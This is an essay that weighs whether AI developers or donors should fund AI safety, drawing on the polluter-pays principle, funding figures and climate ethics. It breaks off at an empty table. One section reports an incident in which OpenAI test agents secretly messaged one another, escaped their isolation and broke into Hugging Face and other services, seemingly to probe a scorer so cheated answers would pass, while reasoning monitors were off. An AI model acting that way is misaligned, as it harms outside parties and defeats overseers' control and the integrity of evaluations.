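# Who should pay for AI safety: developers or philanthropists?

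## What is the dispute, and who pays for AI safety now?

A donor with a million dollars can fund alignment research, which looks for ways to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, or buy bed nets to protect children from malaria. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, faces this choice and funds both. It distributes mainly the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2026 it set aside $175 million for aid programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends. It was also on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety that year, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

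A critic may reply that AI developers should pay for alignment research, so donors should never have had to choose between funding it and buying bed nets. These developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The critic argues that they create the danger the research is meant to reduce and that they have far more money than any charity.

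Environmental policy has a name for this intuition. Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever causes a harm or risk should bear the cost of preventing and repairing it, so a factory that fouls a river pays for the cleanup and the village downstream doesn't have to pass round a hat. Applied to AI, the argument has five steps:

1. AI developers wrongly impose risk on other people. They expose the public to a chance of serious harm, and most of the public never agreed to it.
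2. Those who impose a risk owe the cost of reducing it.
3. Donors therefore have at most a secondary duty to pay, one that falls on them only because developers have not done their part.
4. Donors who pay anyway subsidise the wrongdoer and invite more risk. Developers may spend less on safety when charity covers the work, which economists call crowding out, or take bigger chances because someone else will bear the cost, which they call moral hazard.
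5. So AI safety has a weaker claim on charity than aid to the global poor has.

Someone can reject the conclusion by objecting to any one of these steps. Few developers would deny that there is a risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, reported that Anthropic's own share prospectus referred to "existential risks to humanity". But a defender could say that imposing the risk is not wrong, perhaps because the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier than with only careless ones. Someone else might agree that it is wrong but doubt that developers should pay the whole bill, since customers and investors also gain from AI.

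The claim about subsidy is largely a factual one about how companies set budgets. If developers would spend the same whatever donors did, donors are not subsidising them, however badly the developers behave. The conclusion compares AI safety with aid, so it also depends on whether somebody else owes the cost of the nets and on how much good a dollar does in each area, neither of which the rest of the argument establishes. A donor could agree that OpenAI ought to pay for a piece of alignment research, see that it isn't paying, and still think the next million dollars would do the most good if spent on that research.

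### The duties at stake

A negative duty is a duty not to harm others, such as a driver's duty not to run down a pedestrian. A positive duty is a duty to help others, whoever caused their need, such as a passer-by's duty to call an ambulance for a stranger who has collapsed. Most people treat negative duties as stricter. The driver can't excuse hitting someone by saying that braking would have made him late, but the passer-by may reasonably refuse to give up a week's wages to help. The critic puts developers under the stricter, negative duty and donors under the positive one.

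Primary and secondary duties differ in who should act first. Suppose a father is due to collect his daughter from school at three and doesn't turn up. He had the primary duty, and her teacher now has a secondary duty to wait with her because he failed in his. The teacher can fairly complain about him, but it would be wrong for her to lock the gate and go home. A secondary duty can therefore be urgent, so the critic can't show that donors may leave the work undone just by calling their duty secondary.

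Preventing harm is also different from compensating for it. Courts rely heavily on compensation for ordinary accidents, partly because it encourages prevention. A landlord who might have to pay a tenant's hospital bill has a reason to mend a loose stair. Compensation works poorly for the worst outcomes that AI safety researchers worry about, because a company cannot pay damages larger than everything it owns, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no one to collect. The argument is therefore mostly about paying for prevention, which includes research, testing, oversight and policy work that aims to reduce serious harm from AI.

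### What donors and governments pay

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting people into the field and training them. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. These totals exclude biosecurity, which Coefficient Giving counts separately, at $65 million in 2025. The figures are commitments, which recipients may take years to spend. More than $70 million for the research group Redwood Research covers two years, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. Comparing a year of commitments with a year of company spending therefore somewhat overstates donors' spending.

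The best guide to the rest of the field is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of funders that the grantmaking platform last updated on November 1. For 2025, it lists Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors, at $60 million; the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $35 million; the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic at $30 million; and several smaller funders. These funders total about $157 million, and adding Coefficient's own figure brings the 2025 total to roughly $510 million.

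The totals are less reliable than they look. Manifund puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $409 million, well above Coefficient's figure of $351 million, because it adds up two public grant lists, one of them for a fund that covers global catastrophic risks in general. Yet the same lists leave out some very large grants, including Coefficient's biggest AI safety grant so far, $160 million to a new alignment organisation called Resolution. Some money is also counted twice as it passes from one funder to another. For example, the research nonprofit FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), but some of that money came from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so adding FAR.AI's income to their spending would count it again.

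Manifund's expected figures for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, more than triple the year before, but that total is even less reliable. Longview has since taken down the page with its $200 million target, and Macroscopic's "up to $100m" also covers animal welfare. Another $250 million is Manifund's estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and that had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November. It is unclear whether such money should count as a donor's or a developer's. The same question applies to the 5% of its shares that Anthropic has pledged to charity, a pledge reported in KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

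Donors pay for AI safety even though AI companies are rich, partly because they think the companies won't do certain work. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), Ted Schmitt of the nonprofit lab Ai2 said that the gaps commercial AI won't fill "tend to be policy issues, ethics or safety". Philanthropy's record is awkward, though, because OpenAI itself began as a charity and received about $137 million from donors in its first four years.

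Governments pay less than donors do, at least where a clear figure exists. One of the few official budget lines is for the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models and studies how to make them safer. In its research plans, DSIT, the British science and technology department, allocates the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. That is the institute's whole budget, and it covers more than alignment. In the United States, two federal research agencies jointly run AI Forge, a programme that offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on AI interpretability, control and robustness. The government's overall spending can't be inferred from the size of those awards.

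Governments, AI companies and philanthropic funders all back the Alignment Project, a grant fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute. It opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million and reached £27 million in February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth. The other backers listed in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* include an Australian government department, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funders. More than 800 applicants applied for the first 60 grants. The government promised a second round for summer 2026, but the institute later told applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year.

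### What developers pay

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. About $19 billion went on research and development and nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing, according to a Chinese account of the same story, 金融界's *IPO前“烧钱”不停，曝OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). Some of the total was probably not cash, since OpenAI pays staff partly in shares and Microsoft supplies it with computing credits. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to Nolan, which implies operating costs of around $12.7 billion. Of that, $7.33 billion went on computing and infrastructure.

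| Payer | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $34bn | no full-year figure | All spending (Stan) |
| Anthropic | about $12.7bn | no full-year figure | Operating costs, worked out from Nolan |
| Safety work inside developers | unknown | unknown | No separate line in the reported accounts |
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn expected | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (Coefficient Giving) |
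| Other donors, without the OpenAI Foundation | about $157m | about $600m expected | Sum of estimates, with some overlap (Manifund) |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m | £60m | Planned budget, for financial years starting in April (DSIT) |

OpenAI and Anthropic together spent nearly $47 billion in 2025, and the listed donors together gave a little over 1% of that amount. The $47 billion excludes spending by Google DeepMind, Meta and every Chinese developer. Donations have grown quickly since, but so has the companies' spending. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is nearly five times what Manifund expects all donors to give in the full year.

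Anthropic is not short of cash either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock market filing, put its cash at $131 billion. Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, presumably because it was writing for investors.

Developers' grants to outsiders are small by comparison. At its 2025 rate, OpenAI spends the equivalent of its £5.6 million gift to the Alignment Project in about two hours. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that 11 recipients had received just over $5 million through its AI Safety Fund. Manifund believes that fund is now winding down.

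The companies' in-house spending on safety matters far more, but nobody has a figure for it. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Olson (2026) reckoned that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and called the investment "a rounding error" beside the money for making systems more powerful. If that means 300 people, and each costs a million dollars a year in pay and computing, the total is $300 million, which is less than donors gave in 2025 and well under 1% of what OpenAI and Anthropic spent. Both inputs are guesses, and a few large experiments on expensive chips could make the total several times higher.

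Another way to estimate what companies spend on safety is to count their publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measured the share of companies' published research that concerns safety, but warned that the result might have little to do with what readers really wanted to know. The caution seems right, because a company can publish a cheap safety paper and keep an expensive one secret, so its publications may not reflect its spending.

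So it is not even clear whether donors or developers pay more. OpenAI alone would have matched all the donors on Manifund's list by putting 3% of its 2025 research and development budget into safety. A third of that budget, the share some prominent AI researchers have called for, would have been over $6 billion. Either answer is consistent with the critic's view, since developers might well pay for most AI safety work and still pay far less than they owe.

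Even in good faith, an AI company would struggle to calculate how much it spends on safety, because so much of the work also has a commercial purpose. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something dangerous, and also makes it worth buying. Guarding a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, keeps them from both criminals and competitors. The safety budget looks large if it includes all of this work, but may be very small if it includes only what the company would not have done for its customers anyway.

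The narrow count matters more for the polluter-pays argument, which concerns an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders and that its price leaves out. A factory owner who fixes a leak because it wastes valuable chemicals also helps the river, but the village would be right to ask how much he has spent on dealing with the pollution that costs him nothing.

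## What does the polluter-pays principle require?

The critic's second step is that those who impose a risk should pay to reduce it. Much of this claim's authority comes from environmental policy, where governments have endorsed the polluter-pays principle for half a century. But the rule they first adopted was much narrower than the one the critic's argument requires.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, wrote the first international version of the principle. Under its *Guiding Principles concerning International Economic Aspects of Environmental Policies* (1972), polluters bear the expense of the measures public authorities choose to keep the environment "in an acceptable state". The OECD was also concerned about trade. If one country bought filters for its steelworks and its neighbour made steelworks buy their own, the first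 country's steel would be cheaper, so the OECD advised against subsidies that significantly distorted trade. The rule only requires a polluter to meet the official standard at its own expense, and the polluter doesn't have to pay anything to anyone, as the OECD noted in *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (2002).

This version does little to support the critic's case, because no government has ordered most of the research that AI safety donors fund. The rule against subsidies also has an exception that suits such research fairly well. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Implementation of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1974) advised governments not to help polluters as a general rule, but described aid for experiments with new pollution-control technology as "not necessarily incompatible" with the principle. The OECD was writing about public money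 rather than charity, and it wanted any aid to be selective and temporary. But an unproven method for controlling AI models is more like an experimental pollution filter than one that any factory could buy.

In 1989 the OECD extended the principle to the risk of pollution. It said that the operator of a hazardous plant should pay for reasonable accident-prevention measures required by public authorities. This is the closest official precedent for the critic's claim, because the operator of a chemical plant that has never leaked resembles an AI developer whose models have not caused a catastrophe. But the 1989 text, reprinted in the OECD's 2002 history, excluded nuclear and military installations.

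The United States had already gone further in one respect when Congress passed the Superfund law in December 1980, after the discovery of badly contaminated sites such as Love Canal in New York. Courts have read its liability rules very broadly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025). Liability is strict, so a company can owe money without having been careless. It is joint and several, so one company may have to pay the whole bill for a site that several polluted. It is also retroactive, so it covers waste that companies dumped before the law existed.

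Some polluters had gone bankrupt or vanished, so Congress set up a trust fund to cover their unpaid bills, known as orphan shares, and taxed the chemical and petroleum industries to help fill it. The tax raised $1.6 billion over five years, according to *Superfund*, an overview by the US Environmental Protection Agency. But the industry taxes lapsed at the end of 1995, and Congress made up the shortfall from general revenue, so taxpayers paid for more of the pollution they hadn't caused. Congress has since revived two of the taxes, and some states have copied the model for climate damage.

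By 1992 the principle had become global but vaguer. Principle 16 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) states that the polluter should bear "the cost of pollution", which can include the damage as well as the filters. But national authorities agreed only to "endeavour to promote" this approach, with due regard to the public interest and without distorting trade. The critic can cite the declaration to support the general idea, but it doesn't establish that any particular company owes a specific sum.

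### An economic rule and a moral rule

The polluter-pays principle can be understood as an economic rule or a moral one. The economic rule is that prices should include external costs, so that firms take harm to outsiders into account. The moral rule is that whoever causes a harm owes something to the people who suffer it. The two are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same payment.

Suppose a dye factory releases 100 tonnes of waste a year into a river, and each tonne does $50 of damage to a village downstream. The owner can remove the first 60 tonnes with a simple filter, at $30 a tonne. Removing the other 40 requires special equipment, at $90 a tonne. The government then introduces a tax of $50 on every tonne the factory releases.

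| Waste removed | Owner's cost without the tax | Damage to the village | Owner's cost with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 60 tonnes | $1,800 | $2,000 | $3,800 |
| 100 tonnes | $5,400 | $0 | $5,400 |

The tax changes his cheapest choice from removing nothing to removing 60 tonnes and paying the tax on the other 40. That is also the cheapest outcome for him and the village combined, because the tax adds the damage to his own costs. By the economic rule, he should still release those 40 tonnes, since removing them would cost $3,600 and spare the village only $2,000 in damage. But the tax has to be roughly right. At $20 a tonne, he would pay $2,000 and remove nothing. A government that wanted to tax AI risk in this way would first have to put a dollar value on a small chance of catastrophe.

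The tax works even if the treasury keeps the $2,000 and the village receives nothing. The government could instead pay the owner $50 for each tonne he removes. He would still remove exactly 60 tonnes, and would have $1,200 left after paying for the filter. The river would be just as clean, at least until the payments attracted more dye works. But the two schemes are very different under the moral rule, because in the second the public pays the polluter to pollute less.

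Official versions of the principle mix the two rules. Suppose the government orders the owner to remove 60 tonnes. Under what the OECD calls the strict sense of the principle, he pays $1,800 for the removal and may owe nothing for the other 40 tonnes. Under the broad sense, he also pays for the $2,000 of damage they do. The European Commission has been willing to choose who counts as the polluter on grounds of efficiency or administrative convenience, so a manufacturer may have to pay for waste that its customers throw away. Superfund's retroactive liability is closer to the moral rule, because billing a company for waste it dumped in 1960 can't change what it did then, though it may make other companies more careful now.

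Under the economic rule alone, a donation to AI safety is a mistake only if it weakens developers' incentives or buys too little safety for the money. The critic needs the moral rule to support the claim that developers owe the money.

### The argument over climate costs

Philosophers have developed the polluter-pays principle as a moral rule mostly by debating who should pay for climate change. In 1999 Henry Shue argued that a party that has gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent should bear extra burdens at least equal to that advantage. Simon Caney, another early defender, summarized the basic idea as "those who caused the problem should pay".

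Contributing to climate change can't be enough by itself to create a duty to pay, since nearly everyone emits some greenhouse gas, and some emissions are unavoidable if people are to meet their basic needs. Most defenders of the principle therefore count as polluters only those who emit more than their fair share, as Blomfield (2023) explains in *Who is responsible for the climate change problem?*. She thinks the duty rests on contributing unjustly to the problem, which someone can do unknowingly and without deserving blame. She also thinks philosophers have taken too narrow a view of who contributes. Floods do more harm to people whom others have unjustly kept poor, so in her view whoever kept them poor should share the bill with the emitters. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might share the bill for a cyberattack with a power company that had wrongly neglected its own security.

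The beneficiary-pays principle puts the cost on whoever gains from the harmful activity, whether or not they caused any of the harm. This makes heirs, customers and shareholders liable, but someone has to trace the gains. Mintz-Woo (2023) observes in *Compensation Duties* that an oil company's profits reach its shareholders and its janitors, and then the shopkeepers they buy from. Traced far enough, the gains reach nearly everyone in a rich country. AI has the same difficulty, since many people now use it and many pension funds own shares in the companies that sell it.

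Under the ability-to-pay principle, whoever can best afford to deal with a problem should bear the cost. Of the rivals to the polluter-pays principle, this one matters most to donors, because it could oblige a philanthropist to pay even if she has never built, bought or invested in an AI model. Mintz-Woo reports two objections to it. The first is that being able to pay for something doesn't show that you owe it. The second is that if the rich do have a duty to deal with the worst threats that nobody else is handling, those threats might be global poverty rather than climate change. This objection applies just as well to AI safety. A donor who funds alignment research only because she can afford to has to consider what else she could fund, such as bed nets.

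Few of these philosophers rely on a single principle. Caney has combined polluter pays with ability to pay, and Shue's later work draws on all three principles. Heyward (2021) argues in *Is the beneficiary pays principle essential in climate justice?* that the usual combinations could drop beneficiary pays, because contribution and ability to pay can serve the same purpose.

### Ignorant, dead and poor polluters

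A Victorian mill owner could hardly have known that burning coal would warm the planet, and it seems harsh to charge him for a harm he couldn't foresee. Caney replies that he should still pay, but no more than he gained from the emissions. Heyward thinks he should pay what he can reasonably afford. If the mill did $100 of harm and made $30 of profit, and its owner could reasonably afford $50, he would owe $30 on Caney's view and $50 on Heyward's. Her reason is that a decent person who hurts someone by accident thinks first about the victim rather than their own gain. This seems right, although it means that two equally ignorant polluters could owe very different amounts for the same harm.

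In any case, ignorance excuses polluters only until they could reasonably have known about the harm. Writers on climate ethics commonly date that point to 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report. AI developers would struggle to plead ignorance of dangers they already describe to their own investors.

The mill owner is also dead, and one reply is that companies and states should pay, since they outlive the people in them. Mintz-Woo cites work in which Richard Heede traced most past emissions, excluding those from land-use change, to a surprisingly small number of companies and public bodies. This reply won't satisfy anyone who thinks that duties ultimately belong to individuals and end when they die.

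Other polluters are alive but poor. Caney's "poverty-sensitive" version of the principle excuses people whom payment would push into poverty. He assigns the remaining costs to those who can afford them, and asks more of people whose wealth has unjust origins. The philosopher Christian Baatz assigns them to people who benefited from the emissions. Both require others to pay when the polluter can't, which counts against a critic who thinks that naming the right payer excuses everyone else. But they mainly discuss polluters who cannot pay, while the critic's complaint is about rich companies that could pay and, the critic believes, don't.

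### Paying without having done wrong

The critic first accuses developers of wrongly imposing risk, and a defender may answer that developers have done nothing wrong. That answer may seem to settle the matter, since it can feel unfair to charge people who are not at fault.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a case that suggests otherwise in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978). A hiker caught in a mountain blizzard breaks a window to get into a locked cabin, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm until the storm passes. Almost nobody thinks she should have frozen to death instead, yet she owes the owner for what she damaged and used. Feinberg argued that she had infringed the owner's rights without violating them, meaning that she had acted against them with justification. Some philosophers doubt that distinction, but one can doubt it and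 still think she should pay.

Courts have reached similar results. In a 1910 Minnesota case, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock through a violent storm, and the ship battered the dock. The court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay for the damage.

If a careful AI company really does make the frontier safer, it may be in the hiker's position, justified in going in but obliged to pay for the damage afterwards. The company has less of an excuse, because it could have chosen another business, while the hiker would have frozen outside. The damage she does can also be repaired, since the cabin's owner can buy new furniture with the money she sends. If a child were asleep upstairs, she would have to pay for precautions before lighting the fire, because no payment afterwards could make up for a death.

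Mintz-Woo and the economist Justin Leroux go further and build a principle, "polluter pays, then receives", without assuming wrongdoing. They think emitting is not wrong in itself, but emitting without settling up for its effects is. Those effects are mostly harmful, though a few people gain. Mintz-Woo gives the example of vineyards in the Blog of the APA's *Introducing Climate Ethics and a New Climate Principle*. As California becomes too warm for its vines, growers in British Columbia may get better grapes. The emitters should first pay the Californians for their losses. They can then claim something from the Canadians, whose grapes improved through no effort of their own.

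The claim covers only these passive gains. A farmer who moves to new land or changes her planting to suit the new climate keeps what she earns, partly because she deserves it and partly because people need a reason to adapt. Nobody could make a living building sea walls, for example, if everyone had to hand over whatever they earned as a result of warming.

AI developers might welcome the second half of this principle, since AI also benefits people who never pay for it. But they would have to pay for the harms first, and only benefits they hadn't already been paid for would reduce what they owed, because benefits sold to customers are not externalities.

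### When polluters don't comply

Theories of who should pay usually assume that everyone will. *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice* (McLaughlin 2024) uses this assumption to explain why philosophers of climate justice hardly mention extinction, while climate activists talk about it constantly. According to McLaughlin, the philosophers start with a limit on tolerable warming, and any sensible limit rules out catastrophe. They then divide the cost of staying within that limit as if everyone will do their part, so in the world they describe, extinction has already been prevented.

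McLaughlin thinks that states' persistent failure to do their part is a reason to reconsider the assumption. Even the least demanding of the proposed limits, that warming should not set back the fight against global poverty, now looks out of reach. But McLaughlin doesn't offer a new way to divide the costs. The suggestion McLaughlin finds most promising is that the risk of catastrophe affects what protesters may do, including whether they may damage property.

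Some philosophers think the division should stay as it was. *Globalizing Responsibility for Climate Change* (2011) argues that when one state emits too much, the states that kept to their limits do not have to cut further to make up for it. But the costs of protecting people from the resulting warming rise with every failure to cut emissions, and somebody must still cover them in full.

Suppose three companies each owe $100 million towards a safety programme that needs $300 million to work, and one of them refuses to pay. On a strict fair-shares view, the other two still owe only $100 million each, so the programme fails. If the result is a slightly dirtier river, they can reasonably say they have done their part. That is much harder to accept if the programme was meant to prevent a disaster that could kill everyone, including the people who paid.

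## Do AI developers owe the cost of making AI safe?

A company can shirk its share of a safety programme only if it owed one. The case for charging AI developers is strongest if they cause the risk, know about it, profit from it and could reduce it, and if the people exposed to it never agreed to bear it. Each of these conditions can be checked against an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into another company's systems without being told to.

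### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by having each agent break into a practice program and bring back a hidden piece of text. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these found a way to leave one another messages.

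Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior while working at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had gone on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents could already work out the hidden text, but they expected the test's automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check whether answers had been obtained by cheating, so the agents did not need the attack even to cheat.

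The investigators had six days on site and used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the records. OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, but no other payment, so someone else paid their wages.

The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several of its credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace the credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. It found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public, and it did not say how much the repairs cost. Fortune (2026) reported that by late July OpenAI had found four other services that its agents had breached.

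OpenAI clearly caused this harm. When a criminal uses an AI model to commit fraud, the criminal deserves much of the blame, but no human directed this attack. Hugging Face's software had flaws that let the agents in, and some users had left their credentials exposed online, but these weaknesses don't reduce what OpenAI owes.

How much OpenAI knew beforehand is more contentious. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in July didn't grasp what it meant. Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state also alleges that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI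 for Hugging Face and other incidents*. OpenAI could fairly answer that the agents used software flaws nobody had known about, but a developer that knows it can lose control of its agents can foresee harm without knowing which flaw they will use.

Developers also acknowledge larger dangers ahead, as Anthropic did in its share prospectus. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level that could allow "real loss of control". In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the dangers of more capable models, according to an international scientific assessment by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

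The profit condition is hard to apply to OpenAI, which spent far more than it earned in 2025 and never sold the research model that led the attack. According to Fortune, its staff and executives could still gain millions or even billions of dollars from its planned share sale. But the polluter-pays principle doesn't require a profit, since a dye works that loses money pollutes the river just as badly.

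OpenAI could also have reduced the risk with tools it already had. It uses monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. A later experiment showed that running the model with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get could reduce its attempts to compromise computer systems more than a hundredfold.

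Money was not the obstacle either. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than 0.1% of the company's research and development spending in 2025.

Hugging Face and its users never agreed to any of this. Even if OpenAI had good reason to run the tests, which it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, it would still owe for the damage, just as Feinberg's hiker owed for the furniture that the hiker had good reason to burn. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and within days he was asking OpenAI to contribute.

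One break-in with limited damage is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, but it meets the conditions for a debt and makes it harder for developers to argue that the risk to outsiders is only theoretical.

### What developers can say in reply

Many people who build AI believe that someone less careful would build it if they didn't. OpenAI comes close to saying this when it predicts that many other models, including ones that anyone can download, will soon be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. If a careful company takes a careless one's place, it may have done nothing wrong by entering the business. For example, if the careless company would have created a 4% chance of disaster and the careful one creates a 1% chance, the careful company has made everyone safer. It could even argue that it deserves thanks and shouldn't have to pay for AI safety.

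This reply works only if the careful company replaces the careless one. If both go ahead, the careful company has added 1% to the danger and may have given its rival a reason to hurry. Even if it does replace a worse company, it still runs the remaining risk and could be the one best placed to reduce it. A landlord can't refuse to mend the stairs because a worse landlord would otherwise have bought the building. The reply also depends on the company being careful, which costs money, so a developer that relies on it has a reason to pay for safety. The reply may answer the charge of wrongdoing, but the developer still has most of the duty to pay.

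Developers can also argue that the expected benefits of AI outweigh the risk. Bengio and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about the dangers, agree that AI is already useful in healthcare, science and education. But people who run a worthwhile activity can still owe something to those it hurts. Suppose a railway saves a region $50 million a year, and sparks from its engines burn $1 million of crops. The benefits are large enough for the railway to pay the farmers in full and still leave the region $49 million better off.

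This reply is a better answer to the charge of wrongdoing, at least when the people at risk are also the ones who gain. But the people AI puts at risk often don't gain from it, because a catastrophe could reach places where few people use it. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but Bengio and colleagues put the share at probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

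The public may have accepted the risk, since users and governments plainly want AI. At least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week by early 2026, and the British AI minister hoped that AI would "deliver prosperity for all". Users can accept a risk for themselves but not for others, just as a bus passenger can't accept one on behalf of pedestrians. Governments have a better claim to speak for other people. A parliament, for example, may approve an airport over the objections of those who live nearby.

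But few governments have approved AI in that way. Most measures for managing its risks were still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues wrote, so in most places no legislature had decided how much danger the public should accept. And a parliament that approves an airport can still make it pay for its neighbours' soundproofing. Official support weakens the claim that developers impose the risk without consent, and it may mean that governments should pay part of the cost, but developers still owe their share.

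People disagree very widely about the size of the risk, and this dispute could do more damage to the critic's case, because if there were no real risk there would be nothing to pay for. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. On average, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from each of 18 of the 24 types of risk if companies and governments took no new measures. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

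Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They used stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. But specialists often give higher odds of extreme events than forecasters with good track records, and experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried.

The dispute mostly affects how much developers owe. A one-in-ten chance of $100 billion in damage is an expected loss of $10 billion, while a one-in-a-thousand chance is an expected loss of $100 million, which is still worth spending money to avoid. The experts estimated that new, cost-effective measures would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities from 21.5% to 12%.

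The burden of proof also matters. In March 2025 Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of leaning towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). That approach would reward developers for not looking hard for danger. A company that wants to rely on doubt about the risk should at least pay its share of the work to resolve that doubt.

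### Dividing the bill

Developers don't make AI alone. Chip makers sell them processors, cloud companies rent them data centres, investors fund them, users buy their products and governments permit the work. A chip maker knows what its best products are used for and profits from them, but has little say in how a developer tests a model. A cloud company has more control because it could refuse to rent its machines to a reckless customer. Investors can press a developer to hurry or to wait. A user who has a model write fraudulent emails contributes more directly to the harm than anyone else, while one who asks for a recipe contributes almost nothing.

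Courts already divide damages among companies in chains like this. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, discussed with Filan a case in which one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. Someone harmed by the model could potentially sue all three. In some American states, that person could collect the full amount from one company, as under Superfund, and that company could then recover the others' shares based on how much each was at fault.

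The experts in the Delphi study mostly held developers and governments responsible for addressing AI risks. They rated how responsible seven groups were for addressing each risk, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). Developers of general-purpose AI typically scored 4 or 5, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI scored 2 or 3, and companies that supply computing and data scored comparatively low.

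These ratings support the critic, but they don't directly measure who experts think should pay. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, so an expert might have given governments a 5 because only they can pass laws. The list of groups left out investors and combined data suppliers with computing suppliers. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, which more data can't settle. For donors, the most useful finding is probably the public's low score, since it suggests that few experts thought the people at risk should have to protect themselves.

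An example with invented figures shows how much the choice of principle affects what each party pays. Suppose a safety programme costs $100 million, and six parties have to pay for it. Under the contribution principle, each party pays according to the percentage of responsibility an arbitrator assigns it. Under the benefit principle, each pays in proportion to what it has gained from AI, and under the ability-to-pay principle, in proportion to its spare money. Investors' gains include only what they have made by selling shares, because otherwise the same dollar could count as both the company's gain and theirs.

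| Party | Contribution (share of responsibility) | Benefit (gain from AI) | Ability to pay (spare money) |
|---|---|---|---|
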